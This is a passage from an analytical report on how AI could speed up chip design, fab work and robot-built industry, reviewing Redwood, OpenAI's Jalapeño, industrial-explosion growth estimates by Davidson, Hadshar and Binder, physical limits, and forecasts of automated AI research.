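The working Redwood prototype was less than half as fast as the Nvidia Jetson, but this isn't a fair test of the design because the prototype ran on an FPGA, where circuits run much more slowly than in custom silicon. The prototype ran at 250 megahertz and the Jetson at 1,020, so Redwood did about 1.75 times as much per clock cycle. The projected advantage is the same, which suggests that the forecast amounts to running the same design at roughly the Jetson's clock speed.

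That could prove too optimistic. A processor running a language model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and making the processor four times as fast doesn't speed up the memory. R&D World reports that Architect Labs calibrated its estimate with measurements from the FPGA, which makes it better than a pure simulation. But the design has not yet been manufactured, on an 8-nanometre process or any other. Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*. Architect Labs is preparing to have TSMC manufacture the chip. Nvidia plans to release a successor to the Jetson in the first half of 2027, with twice the performance of the current upgraded model, so Redwood may never compete with the chip in the table.

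### Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a stronger case because the chip exists. It is OpenAI's first custom chip, built for inference (running trained models). TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process. By June 2026, samples were running a coding model in OpenAI's laboratory at their intended speed and power.

OpenAI took its Jalapeño inference chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is a record for a high-performance chip of this type. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) credits AI with exploring possible designs, shortening testing rounds and improving the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fitted onto the chip. The June announcement, *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip*, also credits close work between software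 and hardware engineers and the expertise of Broadcom, which turned the design into silicon. OpenAI hasn't published how much time AI saved, and experienced engineers with a narrow goal and a capable partner might have been quick without it.

The nine months also leave out some of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, say design work began in mid-2024, when the company was first hiring the team. Working samples came about two years later. OpenAI plans to begin installing the chips by the end of 2026.

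OpenAI measured Jalapeño against Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three openly available models and found that, at peak output, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt. The comparison uses each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for Nvidia's. Multiplying by those ratings shows that each Jalapeño chip did about 11% more work than an Nvidia chip on the smallest model, but 17% and 23% less on the two larger ones. Jalapeño is a clear gain if electricity limits how much AI a company can run, but may not be if the number of chips is the limit. Nvidia's package holds two large pieces of silicon, so a comparison by silicon area could come out differently.

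AI's contribution is easiest to see after manufacture, in the programs that run on the chip. For selected parts of one model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. AI also helped engineers get three models that weren't in the original plan running well within two months. This report counts this as software work, but it makes new hardware useful sooner, because a new chip without good programs can perform well below its potential for a long time.

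AI has sped up individual steps in chip design, but projects across the industry have not yet become faster. The Redwood paper contrasts reports of up to tenfold productivity gains in design and verification with the industry's record, in which only 14% of chip projects work on the first attempt at manufacture, the lowest share in nearly twenty years, and 75% run late. Chips have also become harder to design over that period, so these figures don't rule out a benefit from AI. They suggest that time saved on one task is often spent designing a more complicated chip or waiting for someone else to finish another task.

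### Inside the fab

Light blurs at the scale of chip features, so before a fab can print a layout, computers must calculate how to distort the pattern on each mask so that it prints the right shapes. TSMC now does some of this work with Nvidia's cuLitho software, which runs the calculation on the kind of chip used for AI instead of ordinary processors. Nvidia says that 500 of its H100 systems can replace 40,000 conventional ones, and that a mask that took two weeks can be ready overnight.

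Most of that gain comes from better chips, not from AI. Nvidia reported in 2024 that AI roughly doubled the speed again by supplying a good first guess, which conventional physics software then corrected. So AI chips already help make the next generation of chips, in a small feedback loop. The effect on the whole cycle is modest because computers can prepare a chip's dozens of masks in parallel, and saving two weeks shortens a one-year cycle by about 4%. The extra computing power may help more if engineers use it to design elaborate mask shapes that print finer details.

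Developing a new manufacturing process is harder to automate because it depends on physical trials. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), by Keren Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research, compared engineers with algorithms in a simulated task. Each had to find settings for a machine that etches tiny holes with plasma, and each trial cost money. The engineers did better at the start, when there was little data, and the algorithms did better at the fine adjustments near the end. Having an expert start and an algorithm finish halved the cost of reaching the target.

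The algorithms in that study were much simpler than current AI and lacked its general knowledge of physics and chemistry, so the early advantage of human experts may have shrunk. Halving the number of trials needed would let each laboratory do twice as much research with the same number of experiments. In the growth models, this would matter more than faster RTL design, because experiments are the part of chip research that is hardest to replace with extra thinking.

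Fabs also use machine learning to spot defects in images of wafers and to adjust machines that drift out of calibration, which is meant to raise yield, the share of chips that work. Chipmakers guard their yields closely, so outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement comes from AI. Yield can't exceed 100%, so a fab where 80% of chips already work could get at most 25% more working chips from perfect process control. Growth beyond that requires more machines and more fabs.

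### Robots

Little of the routine work in a modern fab needs human hands. Machines process the wafers, and automatic carriers on overhead tracks move them between machines. People mostly do the work that changes from day to day, such as repairs, construction and installation, including assembling ASML's newest lithography machines on site. Robots would have to take over this irregular work to close the chip production loop.

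The best recent results come from simpler jobs. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, but it is more informative than a laboratory demonstration because it took place in a real factory. A robot that fails once in 25 attempts still needs a person nearby. If a job had 20 such steps and the robot could not correct its mistakes, it would complete the job only 44% of the time. Assembling a complicated machine takes thousands of steps, so the robot would have to fail far less often or notice and repair its own errors.

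General-purpose language models can control robots too, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A simulation leaves out worn parts, slippery surfaces and much else that goes wrong in a factory. Still, the result shows that progress in general AI now carries over to physical work to some extent. A software loop that produced much better models might therefore improve robots without waiting for years of separate research.

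Longer deployments give a better idea of output. The robotics company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or about 72 parts an hour. The robots did one narrow task, and people supplied the parts and handled maintenance.

Robots that build robots are much older than humanoids. *Fade to Black*, a 2003 article in the magazine *Business 2.0*, described a factory of the Japanese company Fanuc where robots built about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Yet the number of robots worldwide did not grow explosively. Fanuc had automated the repetitive core of the work, but people still designed the robots, made many of the parts, built the factories and decided how many robots to order. The reasoning behind the growth models implies that while people still do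 those tasks, robot production grows only about as fast as people expand the work they do.

### How far the loops have closed

In the chip technology loop, AI now contributes to every stage of design, but people connect the stages. Redwood comes closest to a small closed loop. Architect Labs ran a small language model on the Redwood prototype and had it look for improvements to the prototype's timing and programs, and it found several. Darth Sahara rightly points out that this is much narrower than what people usually mean by AI improving itself. The model suggested local changes inside a larger system that had already produced the design.

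Jalapeño forms a bigger and slower loop. OpenAI's models helped design a chip that runs OpenAI's models, and the company is already working on a second and third generation. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for much of its computing power. This limits the loop but doesn't break it, because AI researchers mostly need inference. A more serious limit is that Jalapeño depends on TSMC's manufacturing processes and ASML's machines, and neither company redesigns its technology in nine months.

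None of these cases gives a value for the automation share *f* in chip research. Suppose, for illustration, that chip design makes up a third of the industry's research and that AI does half of the design work. The share would then be about 17%, close to the 20% at which chip research alone would cause explosive growth in the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. But that threshold ignores bottlenecks. If new designs depend on new manufacturing processes, and those depend on experiments that people run, automating half of the design work speeds up chip research much less than the 17% suggests.

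A faster design step doesn't necessarily make compute grow faster. Suppose a new chip comes out every two years and doubles the computation a dollar buys, and AI cuts the design time from 24 months to 6. Every later chip then arrives 18 months earlier, so developers have about 1.7 times as much computation per dollar on any given date. This gain happens only once, and if chips still come out two years apart and each still doubles computation per dollar, growth continues at its old rate. To raise that rate, AI would have to make new generations more frequent without making the improvement in each one smaller, or make each improvement larger.

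Even then, better chips account for only part of the growth in compute. Compute has recently grown about 4.2-fold a year, mostly from buying more chips. If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement, so that computation per dollar doubled every year instead of every two, and spending kept growing at its present rate, compute would grow about 5.9-fold a year. That is a real acceleration, but much smaller than "months to days" suggests.

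The chip production loop has barely begun. AI can raise the output of existing fabs a little, and robots can do some repetitive factory work under supervision, but people still build the fabs and install the machines. For now, all chip designs, however good, must share the same limited supply of wafers. TSMC sets that supply when it orders machines and starts building fabs, often years before the chips are designed.

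## Estimates of how far and how fast automated industry could grow

Building and running a chip fab takes human labour at every stage, from mining the raw materials to repairing the machines. If robots could do all of this work, the growth of chip production would depend on how fast machines can make more machines. Two sets of estimates suggest that, even with today's production methods, an economy organised around making more machines could double its output about once a year. Today's economy isn't organised that way, so the first doubling would take longer.

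### Why machines can double their own number

As Trammell and Korinek point out, machines that can fully replace workers can also build more machines. A second robot factory is no harder to build than the first, at least while materials last, whereas research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Doubling the machines therefore doubles what they produce, which puts *r* at 1 even without any improvement in technology. This is why Davidson and colleagues consider chip production the loop most likely to sustain acceleration by itself.

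Any improvement in the machines then makes growth accelerate. If a robot population first doubles in a year, and each doubling brings enough experience to make the next one 10% faster, the doublings take 12 months, 10.9, 9.9 and so on. After five years the population has doubled about six times instead of five, a small difference, but after ten years it has doubled about 25 times instead of ten.

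### AI directing human workers

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the growth of automated industry into three stages: people working under AI direction, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They call the paper a rough research note and acknowledge that it relies on many assumptions.

AI could direct human workers before robots are any good. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they do and advise them as they go. It could also use the data to reorganise whole factories and coordinate large construction projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from better individual work, three from better-run firms, and two from people who move into manual jobs after AI takes over office work. (The product is 12, which they round down.)

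The threefold gain from better-run firms is the largest of these estimates and probably the least well supported. It comes from studies in which firms two standard deviations above the average were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. But such firms may have better equipment or charge higher prices, which AI advice would not provide. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller gap in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In the US data he cites, a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average factory. He attributes only about a third of the spread to things that AI could supply, such as good management. That implies better management would add roughly 20% to output.

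Extra workers also need machines to work with. In Binder's model, running every US plant every hour of the week multiplies the economy's maximum growth rate by 2.3, which suggests that existing equipment could produce roughly twice as much. A twofold or threefold gain therefore looks easier to defend than a tenfold one, at least until people have built a lot of new equipment.

### Robot factories that build robot factories

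In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Many kinds of machine, in many factories, would make parts for one another, so the whole collection could reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that an autonomous system could double in about one year at first, an estimate they reach in two ways.

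One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to about 48% of its physical capital. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years. Fast construction would cost extra, but autonomous factories could run day and night, and superhuman management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

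The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months if it cost $100,000. But that price is based on using factories that will last for years. To double the robot population every few months, manufacturers would have to pay for new factories almost at once and build them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one because AI would replace the paid human thinking that goes into robots today. They trust this method less than the first.

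The "about a year" figure is loose. The paper's appendix concludes with "a few years" and reports that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

How quickly growth would then accelerate depends on how fast robots get cheaper. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same machines can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In most industries, costs have halved after production doubled between one and ten times. That number of doublings is about three for the US economy as a whole, and only 0.2 for computer chips, which are an exception. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five doublings of the robot population for each doubling of its growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year, that range has the following consequences.

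| Doublings of robots needed to double their growth rate | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold growth) | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10 years | 12 months |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 2 years | 17 hours |

The bottom row isn't credible for factories like today's, because nobody could build one in 17 hours. As with chips, the shortest possible production cycle would stop the acceleration long before that. The two middle rows are more useful, but they assume that every part of the system gets cheaper as fast as the robots do. Davidson and Hadshar warn that if factories, machines or infrastructure improved more slowly, they could slow the rest.

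### Nanotechnology

Small things reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their mass and can take in material more quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect machines to shrink until they assemble products on an atomic scale, which they call nanotechnology. They estimate how fast such machines could multiply by looking at living things. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Some bacteria need only hours, but may be too simple to be a good model for machines that must build other machines. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

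One estimate of how fast automated industry could grow starts from the number of robots Earth could power. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If each used 100 watts, like a human body, 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 10^14 of them, over a billion times as many. Extending the learning curves over that range cuts the doubling time from a year to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones, and less than a second on aggressive ones. The sub-second result clearly shows that the extrapolation goes beyond what its data can support.

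The animals are better evidence because they exist, but a fruit fly eats food made by other organisms and produces only more fruit flies. It shows that small, complicated things can copy themselves in days, but this is far from showing that an industry that makes motors, chips and power lines could do so.

### Binder's input-output calculation

Davidson and Hadshar's figure for factories treats manufacturing as a single industry. But robot factories need steel, steel mills need electricity, and power plants need machinery, and a shortage of any of these would hold up the others. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tracks these dependencies with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

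The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Today the US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into a grid. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list each industry's buildings and machines and how fast they wear out. Binder uses the 2017 set, which covers 402 industries.

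If people consume nothing and the economy reinvests everything, every good must satisfy

yearly output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × stock of equipment

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate that all industries can sustain together. The solution also gives the right size for each industry relative to the others.

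An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. It has 100 identical machines, and ten of them wear out each year. A machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and a machine in a machine factory turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. Growth is fastest with 50 machines in each industry. The mills then make 500 tonnes of steel a year, and the factories use all of it to build 50 machines. Ten of these replace worn-out machines and 40 add to the stock, so the equation for machines is 50 = 0 + 10 + 0.4 × 100. The economy grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years.

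Now suppose that each machine needs a human operator and that there are only 100 operators. The 40 additional machines would stand idle, so nobody would build them, and the spare steel would go into consumer goods. This is roughly our situation. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out. When robots can operate the machines, building more becomes worthwhile, and growth can rise to the rate at which the machines can produce more of themselves.

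*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds robots and the computers that control them to the list of things the economy has to make. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock, so it repays its cost in six weeks. One $425,000 share of a data centre replaces more than a hundred workers. In the two-industry example, growth would fall from 40% to 35% if 5 of the 50 new machines each year were robots and computers. The effect in the full model is similarly small.

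The table shows the doubling times, in months, implied by Binder's growth rates as he adds each complication to the previous ones. "Round the clock" allows for maintenance and other downtime, while "every hour" assumes none.

| | Present working hours | Round the clock | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
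| Plus construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder's headline estimate of a doubling roughly every year corresponds to the table's fourth row, for an economy that works somewhere between round the clock and every hour. Consumption matters more than any of the physical complications. The last row is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much people would choose to save in such an economy. Binder's calculations for other industrial countries give growth rates close to the American one, so the result isn't peculiar to the United States.

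These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right proportions. In the two-industry example, suppose only 20 of the 100 machines are in steel mills and nobody can move the others. The mills then make enough steel for 20 new machines, most of the machine factories stand idle, and the economy grows by 10% in the first year instead of 40%. The real economy is similarly unbalanced. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output but would need to make up 17%, and construction's share would need to rise from 5% to 20%.

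The second part of Binder's series models the change industry by industry, with the constraint that living standards don't fall below present levels. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, but energy production grows more slowly because the industry is already large and power plants are expensive. With half-year construction delays and half of output reinvested, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. These times are counted from full automation, which is a long way off because robots still do almost none of the irregular work that the model assumes they do.

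Binder thinks the eventual growth rate could be about twice as high, with doublings every four to eight months, if production adapted to cheap robot labour. Nobody would build offices or driver's cabs. Machines could be cheaper and wear out sooner, because in a fast-growing economy a machine that lasts thirty years is a negligible share of all machines for most of its life. Some production methods from 1947 would make sense again because they used more workers and less equipment. These gains are plausible, but each rests on rougher data than the basic calculation.

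### Energy, ores and land

A solar panel can contribute to growth only after it has produced as much energy as it took to make. If making a panel takes 100 units of energy and the panel produces 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't double in less than about seven days. In an analysis of energy supply, Binder estimates that present-day solar power has a payback time of 1.6 years, counting all the supporting equipment. That payback time alone rules out doubling in less than about 13 months. The whole solar-powered economy doubles in about 17 months, compared with about seven months if it ran on fossil fuels.

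The objection therefore defeats any claim that industry could double in weeks using today's panels, but doubling every year or two survives it. (Readers also pointed out that the four hours of battery storage in Binder's first estimate were too few for a reliable supply, and he agreed.)

Binder answers that today's panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. He sketches a system of very thin panels that last one year, using a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. This system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, including the energy for storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. After adding the factories that make the panels, and delays in building and transport, he estimates that the energy system could double in ten days to a month. Nobody has built such a system, and the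 estimate doesn't cover whether other industries could grow as fast.

Ore supplies would do little to slow growth. Iron, which matters most for machinery, is abundant. Copper is scarcer, and the average ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy five times the present size, miners would be using ore with about 0.25% copper and would need twice as much equipment for each tonne of copper. This would hardly affect overall growth, because mining is such a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil would run short after about two doublings of the economy. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would severely damage the climate, which is why the solar figures matter.

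Davidson and Hadshar argue more loosely that resource shortages have never capped economic growth. That is true of the industrial era, but for most of history the supply of farmland limited how many people could live and work. Binder's case is stronger because he gives quantities. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, likewise complain that people who say physical limits would soon stop growth rarely work out how much growth those limits allow.

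Land and heat eventually limit industrial growth on Earth. By Binder's figures, solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 300 times the power that people use now, which allows only about eight doublings. People would presumably object well before panels covered all the land. Machines on Earth would also make the planet uninhabitable if they released much more energy than it receives from the Sun.

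### Delays, regulation and demand

The faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting for a factory. Binder uses a one-industry model to show this. With a fixed delay between paying for new machines and using them, the growth rate satisfies

growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

If machines could double every 8 months without any delay, a six-month delay would lengthen the doubling time to about 12 months, and a two-year delay would lengthen it to about 20. Long delays also remove much of the benefit of better machines. Making the machines twice as productive would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with a two-year delay it would only cut the doubling time from 20 months to 14.

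The short delays that Binder assumes seem achievable for ordinary factories. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. But he leaves out permitting time when he estimates the faster growth rates, and it slows growth as much as any other delay. If approval turned half-year projects into two-year ones, the doubling time in this example would rise from 12 months to 20.

On regulation, he argues that governments couldn't stop an industrial explosion altogether, because an automated economy could develop almost anywhere and the countries that allowed it would become much richer. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise think that stopping it would take lasting worldwide coordination. These arguments make a permanent global ban seem unlikely, but they don't show that growth would be close to its physical maximum. Governments could still slow it, since mines, power lines and fabs are large, visible and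 easy to delay.

The person who shared Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion, but with growth orders of magnitude below what theorists of explosive growth expect.

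Some readers wondered who would buy all these goods, since people need only so many cars. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand should last through at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend on somebody wanting more machines for reasons other than consumption, perhaps to keep up with a rival country. AI developers might well want more chips even when consumers had enough cars.

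### Chips and other complicated products

Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move over to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. That is reasonable for unloading trucks but much less reasonable for aligning the optics in one of ASML's lithography machines, which might need skills that only a few hundred people have.

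Input-output tables also miss bottlenecks in individual products, because a table with 402 industries groups many different products into each one and treats the industry as able to expand as a whole. If a fab needs a machine that only one company makes, that machine can be the bottleneck even when the industry it belongs to is growing quickly. Binder accepts part of this. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep pace with very fast energy growth, but robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and might not.

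One reader told Binder that cutting-edge chips were plausibly the main bottleneck, and that doubling their production every year with current technology might be difficult. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that extra investment can make up for long lead times. He added that he hadn't looked into it in detail and might have missed a problem "hidden within a larger sector". Another reader suggested that producers could much more easily expand output of older kinds of chip, which don't require extreme ultraviolet lithography.

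Binder's reply is fairly good for industry in general. Steel mills and excavators don't need the newest chips, and in his model the economy still doubles in about 18 months if robots cost ten times as much and need ten times the computing power. But the estimate he uses for the computing power needed to replace a human brain spans four orders of magnitude, so a factor of ten covers only part of the uncertainty. He concedes that growth could slow severely if AI workers need a thousand times as much computing power, though he expects their cost to fall quickly.

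The reply is much less helpful for AI takeoff, where chips are the product that matters. If cars and houses doubled every year while a shortage of lithography machines held back fabs, there would be an industrial explosion without much more compute. Nobody has done a calculation like Binder's for the chip supply chain alone. Until someone does, his yearly doubling is better read as the pace the rest of industry could support than as a forecast for chips.

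### Physical ceilings on the three loops

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each loop could raise effective compute before it came close to physical limits.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | how efficiently any system could learn |
| Chip technology | about 6 | energy needed per calculation |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | energy that Earth can capture |
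| Chip production in space | about 9 more | total output of the Sun |

The estimated gains from software, chip technology and chip production add up to 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all of the Sun's energy. If every three orders of magnitude still bring a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, software could provide about four such jumps, chip technology two, and chip production between two and five.

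The chip technology figure comes from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. For example, a circuit that takes in two bits and puts out one loses information about its inputs. Chips at the limit could do about a million times as much computation as today's chips with the same energy. Davidson and colleagues expect only about two of these six orders of magnitude to come from the present kind of chip technology, and the other four would need a new kind. Reversible computing, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle go past the limit.

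The figures for chip production follow from the supply of energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, which accounts for the nine extra orders of magnitude. Davidson and Hadshar think total energy use on Earth could grow by three or four orders of magnitude. Their figure for chips is five, so they presumably assume that AI will use a much bigger share of that energy than it does today.

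The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI as able as the best human experts will take about 10^29 calculations to train. A human brain does roughly 10^24 while growing up, so matching its efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. They then guess that software could become another seven orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, for a total of 12 (the paper's summary gives 13). No known system learns that efficiently, so nobody can check this guess. If software could beat the brain by only two orders of magnitude, its total room to grow would be seven, less than the 11 for hardware on Earth. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out software progress other than gains in training efficiency.

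Davidson and colleagues think there is so much room to accelerate that effective compute could conceivably end up doubling about every day, compared with about every three months recently. That is a theoretical maximum, and for hardware it relies on the comparison with fruit flies.

### What industrial growth adds to compute

If chip production doubled every year, it would still grow more slowly than compute has recently, which is 4.2-fold a year. An automated industry might add very little to this growth in its first few years, while the economy was still building mills and power plants.

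Today's growth in AI compute depends partly on AI developers buying a larger share of the world's chips, and they can't increase that share forever. If the share stops rising, the economy grows by 3% a year, and computation per dollar still doubles every two years, compute grows about 1.5-fold a year, or 1.6 orders of magnitude in a decade. If chip production doubles every year instead, compute grows about 2.8-fold a year, or 4.5 orders of magnitude in a decade. The second estimate assumes that fabs can expand as fast as the rest of industry, which is the weakest point in the argument.

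If automated industry doubled once a year, it would take about 17 years to reach the limit of the five orders of magnitude of growth available on Earth. If robots improved at the middle rate in Davidson and Hadshar's range, it would take less than five years.

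## Forecasts of when the hardware loops could close

Estimates of how fast automated industry could grow start from the point when machines can do all the work. Forecasters who predict when that will happen disagree by decades, but most don't predict it. They give dates for AI that can write all of a company's software, or do any job that a person can do at a computer, and expect robot-built chip factories later, without saying when.

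These forecasts are most useful for showing which assumptions lead to which dates. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), at the Centre for Future Generations, describe five futures, from a plateau in AI's abilities to a rapid takeoff, and aim to clarify assumptions rather than predict one outcome. *AI 2027* (2025), the best-known scenario, tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. It calls its task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a world war in 2027 would go, but attempts it because working out a whole story makes people notice questions they would otherwise miss. Each added detail makes such a story less likely to come true, even though it can make the story feel more likely.

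### Three orders of events

The gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios that Davidson and colleagues sketched in 2025 differ mainly in when hardware starts to matter. In the gradual scenario, hardware matters from the start. In the bumpy scenario, it matters only later, because software progress stalls after improving AI by only about as much as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and further progress has to wait for new chips and fabs. In the rapid scenario, hardware progress takes over before software progress slows noticeably.

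Davidson and colleagues find all three scenarios fairly plausible and give no odds for them, but their odds of acceleration (50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three loops) imply rough figures. The bumpy and rapid scenarios, in which software alone is enough, together get about half. The gradual scenario, in which acceleration starts only once chip production is added, gets 15%. Another 25% goes to a case that none of the three scenarios covers, in which software stalls, better chips restart the acceleration, and robots aren't needed. That case deserves more attention than it gets, since chip design is the part of hardware work where AI has made the most progress.

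Hardware could also expand before software takes off. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts a "silent" intelligence explosion, which begins in a world much like today's, with a "turbocharged economy", where AI speeds up many industries before the intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours considers a similar scenario quite likely. In its version, AI progress slows after 2028 as compute becomes harder to scale up, and AI remains useful but can't work autonomously. The last obstacles are overcome in the 2030s, and a software explosion then begins in a world that already has many more robots.

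### Software first, then hardware

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that software would come first. Their argument rests on the shorter software cycle and on how quickly AI is improving at research. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take a person several months. They call this extrapolation tentative, but say that people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within the next few years.

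If an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power than today's models, a company could put millions of AI engineers to work on chip design without buying new chips. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of research tasks AI models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

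The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed dates. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

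The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again. It includes a simple calculation based on Kokotajlo's estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028, counting from mid-2026.

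The main uncertainty in this result is whether the speed-up keeps growing at its present rate. Its starting value matters less. METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought its method produced figures that were too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the automated coder by only about a year, while lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten would delay it by nearly two. Kokotajlo's co-author Brendan Halstead suggests that growth could slow if AI's judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit the speed-up.

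The forecasters also compared *AI 2027* with events since its publication and found that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. That is a fairly good record so far, but the comparison covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI does most of the research and long before robots build factories.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt also raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He cites AI's large improvement on software tasks whose answers can be checked easily and with few resources. The hardware loops might lag because checking a new way to etch a wafer takes a laboratory and a batch of wafers.

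None of these forecasts gives a date for hardware, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their forecasts by hand to account for it. Lifland again made takeoff faster than the group's model predicts, mainly for this reason. Halstead thinks automated hardware would make it quite unlikely that AI takes five years or more to get from automated coding to matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. He therefore limited this period in each simulation to two, five or ten years, or left it unlimited, choosing among the four at random. In effect, he guesses that at least half the time, hardware would get AI there within five years if software had not already done so.

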